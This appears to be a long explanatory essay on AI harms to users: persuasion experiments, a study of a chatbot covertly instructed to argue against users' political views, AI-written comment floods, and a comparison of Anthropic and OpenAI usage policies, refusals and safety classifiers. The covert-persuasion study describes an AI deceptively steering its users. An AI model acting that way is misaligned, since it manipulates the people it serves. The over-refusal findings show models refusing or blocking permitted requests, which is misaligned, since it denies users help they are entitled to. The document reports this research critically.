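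Some harm to users is visible in a single output, such as a fasting plan for someone who has just written that she is fourteen and skips meals. A delusion usually becomes visible only over a whole conversation, because each reply may be only a little too agreeable. Dependence develops over weeks, so it appears only in the account's history. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Loneliness is hard to see in any record the provider keeps, so the researchers in the trial had to ask people about it. A filter that checks one answer at a time can therefore stop the fasting plan but will miss most dependence.

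### Persuasion in an open argument

Persuasion is often healthy. It does harm when the persuader lies or hides who is behind the message, and the harm grows with the persuader's skill.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

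The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the issues by vote, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI still moved opinion about four points more than these debaters did.

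AI's advantage was mostly speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinion moved.

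True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. For anyone concerned about misinformation, this is the most worrying result in the study, because a persuader who is free to make things up has an unlimited supply of claims.

The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

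When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter much more than the same conversation a year earlier.

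### Persuasion hidden in ordinary use

The participants in those experiments were paid to sit through an argument. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on such "enforced exposure". People who use a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet may never discuss politics with it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this more natural setting. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening,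 such as a question about jobs or savings, and at most once per conversation. The other users had the same chatbot without the secret instruction. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The margin of error for the hidden argument ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect on that question could be zero. The researchers also combined three questions into a more sensitive index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. On that index, the hidden argument had an effect of 0.034, just distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

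The two studies are consistent because persuasion requires a person to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. A paid experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, but in ordinary use people often never see it. Even after the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page, 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

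The secret instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had been as effective as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18, but it was only 0.034. The arguments people encountered were therefore about a fifth as effective as the open conversation, and this reduced the average effect more than their limited reach did.

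One reason is that the hidden arguments were brief. A typical hidden-argument conversation had about 54 words on basic income, against 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have worn off by the final survey. The effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, though the researchers caution that this comparison was not randomised. The same chatbot was more persuasive when it had people's attention. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with it, and a similar secret instruction moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations.

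These results should ease the common fear that a company could swing an election by quietly instructing its chatbot to favour one side, because a subtle instruction has little effect and a forceful one is easy to notice. Even the subtle instruction made users rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and less willing to recommend it. Chatbots also have few opportunities to influence votes. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count from September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

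The fear still has some basis. The experiment covered one policy that few people feel strongly about, and participants knew they were in a study. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive. A one-point shift, if real, could also decide a close election.

Hidden steering is harder to recognise in a single output than an open argument, because a passing remark about basic income looks like ordinary conversation. People can detect it by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and noticing that the answers have begun to favour one side. Velez and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits, which would work even when the provider is doing the steering. If a customer of the provider is responsible, the instruction to persuade should be in that customer's account records. Someone would have to look outside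 those records to check whether the customer has told the audience who is paying.

### How much AI adds to misinformation

People lied in politics and campaigns bought advertisements and hired writers before chatbots existed. Sceptics therefore ask about AI's marginal effect, meaning how many more people it misleads than would have been misled anyway. Chen, Kalla and colleagues took this approach in their 2025 study, comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Earlier research had found language models no more persuasive than standard campaign methods. A slightly better-written lie also adds little if it reaches nobody new, since even Hackenburg and colleagues accept that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade.

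In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. So the older claim about persuasiveness no longer holds. The claim about reach has held up better, since the hidden-argument experiment shows how hard it is to get a political message into everyday use.

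AI can also reduce misinformation. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger reduction than the open conversation in their own study produced. Ordinary political advocacy is often misleading too, so a chatbot that replaced some of it might leave voters better or worse informed, depending on the chatbot's accuracy.

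On balance, the sceptics are right about everyday chatbot use today. Their case is weaker where someone can get people into a long exchange, for instance by text message, because a campaign no longer needs a human volunteer for every conversation. Their argument also covers only what people come to believe, and a large volume of text can do damage without changing anyone's opinion.

### Floods of harmless text

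Southern California's air regulator received 20,000 comments about proposed rules for gas appliances. The regulator covers more than 17 million residents, yet most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media, a clean energy news site. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick to deliver the emailed comments. In June 2025 the regulator's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

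The Los Angeles Times concluded that the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered, but the number of emails isn't evidence of why any member voted as they did. In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that it was still unclear who had paid for the campaign, how many people's names it had used without consent, and whether anyone had broken the law.

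A rough calculation shows why such floods have become easier. Suppose people write 20,000 letters averaging 200 words each. At the elite debaters' pace of about 34 words a minute, each letter would take about six minutes, and all of them nearly 2,000 hours. An official reading 200 words a minute would need 333 hours, so the senders would spend about six hours for every hour of the official's time.

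Now suppose a model writes the letters for $15 per million words, so the batch of four million words costs $60. If the official's time costs $30 an hour, reading the batch still costs $10,000. The sender now pays less than a cent for each dollar of the official's time. The prices are assumptions, but even if the model cost ten times as much, the sender would pay only six cents.

The official also loses information about how many people care, because spending $60 is evidence only that one person does, while two thousand hours of writing was decent evidence that many did.

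Before AI, campaigns could already send thousands of identical form letters cheaply, but an official could group them and read one. AI makes every letter different, so simple grouping fails. Officials could use AI to summarise the letters, which would again save them reading time. They still wouldn't know how many people really objected, and the summary might leave out a comment from the one resident who knows that a particular road floods every winter.

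Checking the senders takes even longer than reading the letters. At ten minutes per person, contacting all 20,000 in California would take more than 3,300 hours. If they answered at the same rate as the regulator's small sample, fewer than 600 would reply.

Other readers have the same problem. Volunteers who maintain free software have to investigate any plausible bug report, because it might describe a real security hole, and it can take hours to establish that the bug in a well-written report doesn't exist. An editor who receives a machine-written article may have to find an expert to review it. Fake hotel reviews harm travellers who book a bad room and honest hotels that lose customers.

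As with the wind farm letters, a flood of letters is visible only in an account's history, not in any single output. But high volume alone doesn't prove misuse, because an advocacy company that writes 20,000 letters for 20,000 willing residents can leave the same records as one that never asked them. The developer could limit the volume or require proof of consent, but only the residents know whether they agreed.

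The recipient is often better placed to find out. A booking site has records of who stayed at a hotel, and a public authority can make people verify their identity before they comment. Verification takes honest people some effort too, and a few of them will give up.

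## What acceptable-use policies forbid and require

An AI provider's acceptable-use policy can set rules for everyone who uses its system, whereas a council that makes people verify their identity protects only its own inbox. Someone who breaks the provider's rules usually risks losing their account rather than being prosecuted.

### From developer to deployer to user

Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers make their rules binding in one of two ways. A developer that runs its model on its own computers usually puts the rules in its terms of service. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, incorporate its usage policies, so a business that signs up agrees to both. A developer that lets people download a model can put the rules in the copyright licence instead. The licence for xAI's Grok 2 model allows commercial use only if the licensee and its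 affiliates follow xAI's acceptable-use policy, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences. Whether courts would enforce such a licence is uncertain.

Visitors to the website that writes letters to the council accept its owner's terms, not the developer's. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is written to apply to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and a visitor may never have heard of Anthropic. Anthropic's main leverage is over the owner, who can lose access to the models because of what visitors do. The owner therefore has good reason to copy the rules into the website's terms and enforce them.

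Some companies reproduce the model developer's policy in their own documentation, as Databricks, a data company, does with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require companies to get OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models, but not before using a model only to power features in their own applications.

Contracts can also pass the cost of misuse on to users. Klyman notes that Meta's licences for its Llama models make users cover any claim that a third party brings against Meta over their use of the model. OpenAI accepts more of the risk for intellectual property. Under its *Service terms* (2026), it agrees to cover customers who build on its models against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer or its end users knew or should have known of the problem.

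Klyman objects that these policies give people duties they can't carry out. It is reasonable to hold someone responsible for mass-producing posts that promote self-harm, but much less so when the user wants to hurt themselves and has turned to a chatbot for help. Anthropic's current wording has this problem because it forbids "requesting methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise". The clause makes sense as a guide to what Claude should withhold, but it also means that people with eating disorders, who are most at risk, breach their contract by asking for a fasting plan that would harm them.

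Klyman distinguishes an acceptable-use policy, which governs users, from a model behaviour policy, which governs the model. For instance, developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to ask for something rude. The two kinds of policy influence each other. For example, OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because it violated the usage policies of the time. But a refusal doesn't prove that the user broke a rule, and Anthropic now tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

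Western governments have regulated acceptable-use policies lightly. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce the policies or ban any particular use. China requires providers to act against users who break the law, and its 2024 guidance lists 31 risks that developers must address.

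### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman's study shows what developers chose to forbid when the law left the choice to them. It describes their policies as of April 2024, so it is a baseline rather than a guide to current rules.

Klyman searched a list of developers for binding rules, looking in each one's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any document these referred to. Klyman found policies from 30 developers, 19 of them American. Twelve of the 30 released their main model's weights for anyone to download.

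Klyman then went through every policy line by line and listed each distinct use it prohibited. Different actions involving the same thing counted once, so a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became "spam". On a second pass, Klyman marked every policy 1 or 0 for each item, giving a 1 only where the wording was nearly identical. The final list had 127 prohibited uses. About a third concerned content that might be illegal, so most of the rules forbade things the law generally allows.

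All 30 developers banned illegal content in general terms. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse material each appeared in 21 policies. Only nine developers restricted political content such as campaigning, eight restricted medical advice, seven weapons and four plagiarism. Four mentioned eating disorders. Anthropic and OpenAI did not, though both now ban such content.

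More developers explicitly banned misinformation than child abuse material. Klyman suggests that some may therefore care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability, but the counts are weak evidence for this. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a general ban on illegal content already covers it. Misinformation is mostly lawful, so a company that wants to forbid it has to name it.

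The policies also varied greatly in detail. Anthropic's had 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's had 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 prohibitions, against 20 for the others, even though they can rarely see what their users do. Klyman offers several explanations, including that many of these developers reuse a standard licence with a long list of restrictions, and that a company gives up little by adding a rule it can't enforce.

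Klyman compared pairs of policies by calculating the share of the 127 items on which they matched, either because both banned a use or because neither did. Anthropic's policy matched each of Meta's, Mistral's and Cohere's on less than 60% of the items. A distributor such as Amazon Web Services, which offered models from all four companies, would therefore have had to enforce a different set of rules for each.

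High scores on this measure can mislead, because short policies match mainly on the uses that neither bans. The American company Together banned seven uses and the Technology Innovation Institute six. Even if their lists had nothing in common, the two policies would match on 114 of the 127 items, or 90%.

### The current rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's new version took effect on 12 November and runs to 17 pages, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's followed on 20 November and is much shorter.

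Anthropic has 15 groups of prohibitions that apply to every user, ranging from weapons and attacks on computer systems to spam, disinformation and psychological harm. A separate set of rules allows certain high-risk uses on two conditions. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it to someone as advice, and the person affected must learn that AI helped produce it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result.

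These conditions apply in 11 areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal status or disputes. For example, if a letting agency uses Claude to rank applicants for a flat, someone who understands lettings must review the ranking, and the agency must tell the applicants that it uses AI. If the agency only asks Claude to explain how deposits work, neither condition applies, because general information is exempt. An insurer may also pay a claim in full without human review, because that decision is wholly in the customer's favour, but a decision to pay only part of the claim needs review.

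It is less clear how the policy applies when someone asks Claude about their own rash, a very common kind of use, because that person is both the user and the one who might rely on the answer. The medical area includes interpreting a person's symptoms, and none of the exemptions mentions people asking for themselves. Anthropic presumably doesn't expect these users to find a doctor before they read the reply, but users have to infer that.

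Anthropic also has rules for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval, such as a robot arm or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and something other than the model must enforce the machine's limits on speed, force or dose. Meta's earlier policy for Llama 2 was less precise. Klyman points out that it banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" without defining the term, which could have stopped a robotics company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands.

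Further guidelines cover particular products. Consumer chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and companies that serve minors must follow extra guidance. Anyone who builds an agent, a system that carries out tasks through browsers and other tools, is responsible for keeping its actions within the policy.

OpenAI arranges most of its rules under four aims: to protect people, respect their privacy, keep young people safe and "empower" people to make their own decisions. It puts academic dishonesty, fraud and election interference under the last aim because it sees each as manipulating people or limiting their choices. The rules for young people are stricter than those for adults. OpenAI forbids promoting disordered eating to anyone, but it also forbids promoting "unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior" to minors. A company's app that can advise adults on losing five kilos by summer might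 therefore break the rules by giving the same advice to a fourteen-year-old.

OpenAI's high-risk rule prohibits automating "high-stakes actions" without human review in 12 areas, most of which overlap with Anthropic's. Under this rule, the letting agency would again need a person to check its decision, but that person wouldn't have to be qualified, and the agency wouldn't have to tell applicants about the AI. OpenAI does require professional involvement from anyone who offers a tool that gives others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence. The involvement must be "appropriate", which OpenAI doesn't define.

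### Rules against lawful conduct

Both companies forbid users to break the law, but many of their other rules reach conduct that is legal in many places.

| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Handing in AI-written coursework | Bans it without "proper permission or attribution" | Bans "academic dishonesty" |
| Hiding who paid for a message meant to influence the public or officials | Bans it | Has no specific rule, but bans deceit and lobbying |
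| Creating falsely independent websites to influence AI answers | Bans it | Has no specific rule, but bans deceit and spam |
| Writing erotica for adults | Bans it | Has no general ban |
| Sustained and needless cruelty to a model | Bans it | Has no rule |
| Sending honest campaign messages at scale | Allows it on conditions | Bans it |
| Real-money gambling | Has no specific rule | Bans it |

The coursework rules differ more than they appear to. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) also banned "academic dishonesty", but under the current version, whether a use is allowed depends on whether the student had permission or gave proper attribution. That leaves the main decision to the school. Read literally, the new wording also applies outside schools, and covers an employee who uses Claude to write a report for a manager and does not mention it.

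The rules on sponsorship and websites belong to a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already banned these uses, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both commercial and political deception.

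The rule on websites addresses a fairly new kind of manipulation, aimed at chatbots that search the web. A mattress company could use Claude to create 20 review sites that seem unconnected and all recommend its product. A chatbot might then treat them as independent evidence and recommend the mattress too. Anthropic forbids this because the sites misrepresent their origin. The company can still praise its mattress on its own website, even if it wants chatbots to find the page.

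The sponsorship rule could matter in cases like the 20,000 emails to southern California's air regulator, where it was unclear who had paid for the campaign. A sponsor that used Claude and deliberately hid its role would break Anthropic's policy even if every resident had agreed to send a letter. The 500 letters from invented residents would break a different rule, which bans fake personas that mislead people about how many others hold a view.

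Cruelty to a model is lawful, but unlike the other prohibited uses, it may not fit the definition of legal but harmful, because nobody knows whether a model can be harmed. Anthropic is studying whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). The company's rule against abusing models covers extreme, repeated cruelty with no apparent purpose, and still allows users to express frustration, push back or do research on models.

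Some rules mainly protect the developer's business. In Klyman's study, six developers banned users from training other models on their outputs, and 16 more banned using their models to build a competing service. OpenAI's new policy has an unusually detailed version that also forbids using its models to score, label or filter training material for a rival. OpenAI argues that copying a model's abilities without its safeguards is dangerous. That concern is valid, but the rule would also protect OpenAI from a competitor whose model was safe.

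### Politics and sexual content

The two companies differ most on elections. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech, but not to write emails to voters, run a public chatbot or decide which voter should receive which message. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

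Anthropic allows honest campaign material but forbids false information about candidates and voting, fake endorsements, and messages that falsely appear to come from a real candidate or official. It also forbids using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is closer to Anthropic's approach. Google doesn't ban campaigning, but it forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes that are intended to deceive. The policy is dated December 2024, and ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a copy captured by an automated tracker on 21 October 2026, still had that date. Klyman found that Meta's terms for Llama 2 didn't ban political content either.

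The companies' rules on sexual content differ. Anthropic bans any depiction of sex acts and erotic chat, even in fiction, so a novelist who asks Claude for an explicit love scene breaks the rules. Google also bans sexually explicit content, but says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. OpenAI bans sexual violence, intimate images of people who have not consented, and anything that sexualises minors or exposes them to sexual content. It has no general rule against erotica for adults, although its models may still refuse to write some of it. Meta's 2024 terms prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

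xAI has been the most permissive in practice. In July 2025 it released a "spicy" mode for generating images and video that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. It restricted edits of real people only after the scandal over Grok's bikini pictures. The company's current policy, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), appears under a new corporate name and describes its aim as to "maximize your control" while keeping use lawful, responsible and safe.

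None of these companies is the strictest on everything. OpenAI has the tightest rules on campaigning and looser ones on sex, while Anthropic is stricter on sex and looser on campaigning. An honest campaign email and a love scene between adults are both lawful, and neither obviously hurts anyone, so the differences make more sense as judgements about which mistakes would be worst for each company than as a shared view of harm.

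### How the rules changed

OpenAI used to check developers' products before they launched. In 2021 it set case-by-case requirements and said it would not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. In March 2022 it reorganised its rules around "App Review", in which developers submitted their applications for approval. That October it stopped making them wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register at all and said it would instead use "automated and manual methods" to monitor for violations.

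Advance review let OpenAI ask what a product was for, which a single prompt seldom reveals. But OpenAI would have struggled to review the enormous number of applications that followed, and approving an application did not control what its users would do with it. Once OpenAI dropped the review, its rules depended much more on detecting violations afterwards. It has since brought approval back for a few cases. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), these include law enforcement uses, national security uses, and companies that sell direct access to its models.

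Anthropic's policy changed most on politics. Anthropic said in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that it had consistently banned campaigning and lobbying. The version that took effect that June forbade users from promoting any "candidate, party, issue or position", which, taken literally, ruled out a persuasive essay about school uniforms.

Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025). From September 2025, Anthropic therefore limited the ban to political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo reports that Anthropic also removed the targeting rule in November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections.

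The available figures suggest that few people break the election rules, at least in ordinary chats. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week violated the company's election policies, which would be no more than about five conversations. That is too few for a precise estimate, and the count depends on Anthropic recognising violations. One account could also do a great deal of harm, since a single conversation can produce a message that a campaign sends to thousands of people.

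Until the same revision, anyone who used Claude to automatically generate and publish media content had to have a person review it and disclose the use of AI. Rijo notes that this use is no longer on the high-risk list, so a website can now publish machine-written news without either step, as long as it doesn't deceive readers in some other way. Anthropic also lowered the threshold for penalties from learning that someone had broken the rules to suspecting it.

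### Fifty messages to voters

These choices matter even for a small request. Suppose a volunteer for a council candidate has canvassers' doorstep notes on 50 voters and asks an AI model to write a text message tailored to each one. A parent will read about a school crossing and a pensioner about a bus route. Every claim is true, each message names the campaign, and the volunteer will check all 50 before sending them.

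OpenAI forbids this. Its list of prohibited uses includes individualised campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", and the rule applies to everyone, including a volunteer with no official role. The only doubt is whether 50 texts count as "scaled", the word OpenAI uses in its definition of campaigning. The volunteer could argue that they don't, because a person could write that many by hand in an evening. That argument would probably fail, because the list specifically includes individualised messages.

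The same 50 paragraphs might be forbidden as texts but acceptable if the volunteer plans to read them aloud on the doorstep. OpenAI allows help with scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. It forbids using the model to decide which voter should hear which message, but here the volunteer has already decided. OpenAI would have to determine whether a script tailored to one voter is help for a speaker or an individualised message for distribution.

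In June 2024, the request broke Anthropic's rule against promoting a candidate. In October 2025, it would almost certainly have broken the rule against targeting voters with individual data. It has probably been acceptable since 12 November 2026.

"Probably" is needed because two other rules might still apply. Anthropic forbids automated messages to voters "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". The 50 texts name the campaign but don't mention Claude. It is unclear whether that omission counts as concealment, whether 50 texts are "at scale", or whether messages are automated when a person reads each one.

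The source of the data also matters. Anthropic's section on surveillance forbids targeting people without their consent by monitoring, for example, their online activities or associations, and this includes analysing data collected earlier. Notes about a bus route seem harmless, but if the campaign had bought each voter's browsing history, Anthropic could reasonably treat the request as surveillance. Campaigns are therefore still not free to use whatever data they like, even though the old rule on vote targeting has been removed.

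OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because a request for 50 individual campaign texts plainly breaks it. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the claims are true and who is really sending them, and the conversation may not show either. But OpenAI's rule also stops an honest candidate who can't afford a copywriter from using AI to write the texts, while a richer rival can pay people to write the same messages. In the experiments on persuasion, long conversations moved opinion far more than brief remarks did, so 50 truthful texts would probably do little harm. The case for a ban is stronger when a campaign wants to hold a million long conversations with voters, but OpenAI covers that with a separate ban on public campaign chatbots.

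### Who decides what the words mean

Much of the wording in these policies has no clear limits. Anthropic bans "misleading" information about any person or organisation, which could cover many advertisements. OpenAI bans lobbying, but its guidance on campaigning does not define the term. A real resident who uses ChatGPT to write one honest objection to a wind farm is trying to influence an official decision, which could count as lobbying. OpenAI presumably doesn't want to punish that person, but its policy has no exception for them.

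Satire raises the same difficulty. Anthropic allows parody when it is "clearly disclosed". If a user generates a script in which the prime minister sings an apology, whoever reviews the account will have to decide whether it needs a label or is clearly disclosed already because nobody could mistake it for a real speech.

The companies also keep some discretion. Google may make exceptions where it thinks that "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. OpenAI may withdraw access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", so a customer could lose access without breaking any listed rule. Klyman points out that large corporate customers may be able to negotiate better terms, while individuals have to accept the standard ones.

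Vague rules can be harder to evade than precise ones. If OpenAI defined "scale" as 100 messages, a dishonest campaign could send 99 from each of several accounts. Precise rules can also block harmless uses and miss harmful ones. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had one of the clearest rules in Klyman's study, which prohibited automatically posting its model's output to any public website where more than 100 people might see it. The rule would have stopped a charity from automatically posting a summary of bus times for 101 readers, but it would not have covered 500 fake letters emailed to a single planning officer.

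## Checking prompts and outputs one at a time

A policy affects a conversation only when the model or other software applies it. Suppose someone asks a fitness app, built on another company's model, for a month of very low-calorie meals. An adult whose doctor has prescribed such a diet and a teenager with an eating disorder might type the same sentence.

As with the wind farm letters, classifiers can check the prompt and the reply, and the model can refuse or answer only in part. All this happens within seconds.

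If a check flags a problem, the software can let the reply through, ask the model for a safer one, add a warning or a helpline number, or block the reply. It can also log the conversation for someone to read later. *Behold Mythos!* describes another option, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5. When a prompt seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or a few other sensitive fields, a less capable model can answer it, and a message tells the user about the switch.

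A false alarm then inconveniences the user only slightly. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues that getting the weaker model about 5% of the time is still much better than having only the weaker model. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in rare expertise, but it would not protect the teenager, because a weaker model can write a harmful meal plan just as well.

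### Refusing, or answering in part

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this approach failed. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting a firework compound from a distance, using two wordings, one slightly more suspicious than the other. The model refused the more suspicious request and answered the other in full.

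OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion, trains the model to assess its own reply instead of the user's motives. The model can answer directly, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

Suppose the person asking for the diet has mentioned skipping meals for days. A complete meal plan might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds calorie targets, explains the risk and suggests how to raise the subject with a doctor might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can.

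The method makes replies more helpful. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained replies. The reviewers saw only prompts related to illicit behaviour, so the result is indirect evidence about replies to prompts on diets or propaganda.

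Partial answers are also hard to grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a September report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1, describes a case in which the model declined to give a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Someone who runs a needle exchange might well consider the same reply good advice.

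A simple count of refusals misses these differences. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale instead. The steps, in order, are a direct answer, a hedged or partial answer, a plain refusal, a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown in which the model also rejects safe related requests or scolds the user.

The model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic tested the model with single prompts that could reinforce disordered eating. The model responded harmlessly to 95.7% of them without a system prompt and to 99.4% with the one from Anthropic's Claude app. In that system prompt, Anthropic tells the model to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder. The fitness app's owner has to write similar instructions to get this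 protection.

### From a written rule to a score

A classifier needs a more specific rule than "do not promote eating disorders", so its makers first draw up a taxonomy, a list of categories with definitions and borderline cases. Tips for hiding weight loss from parents would be a violation, for instance, but a question about recovering from anorexia would not. They then gather examples, some real and some written by people or models, and label each one. The classifier learns from these to score new text, and whoever runs it sets the score above which text is flagged.

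*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current classifier of this kind, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. It covers 14 categories, including self-harm, fraud and hate. Its makers trained it on 60,361 examples labelled by a panel of language models, and on another 106,978 for which a larger model supplied probabilities. The panel's labels matched the majority view of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of replies, so some of what the classifier learned was probably wrong, or at least debatable.

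Iris gives every request or reply 14 scores between 0 and 1. If the diet request scored 0.4 for self-harm, it would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but be flagged at 0.3. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more safe requests. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the safe requests in Reflection's test, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. Allowing it to flag 10% of the safe requests raised that to 88.6%.

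Ovalle and colleagues held several other classifiers to the same 5% limit:

| Classifier | Source of its rules | Harmful requests caught | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Training | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Shieldstral, 3B | Policy text | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | Policy text | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B (general-purpose model) | Policy text | 66.1% | 39.5% |

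Iris had an advantage because Reflection wrote the test and trained Iris on the policy behind it. On public tests, after the researchers removed items that conflicted with that policy, the best general-purpose models did about as well as Iris. But the table also reflects a technical difference. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1, so an operator who raises the threshold to avoid flagging innocent users also misses many true violations.

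### Classifiers that read the policy

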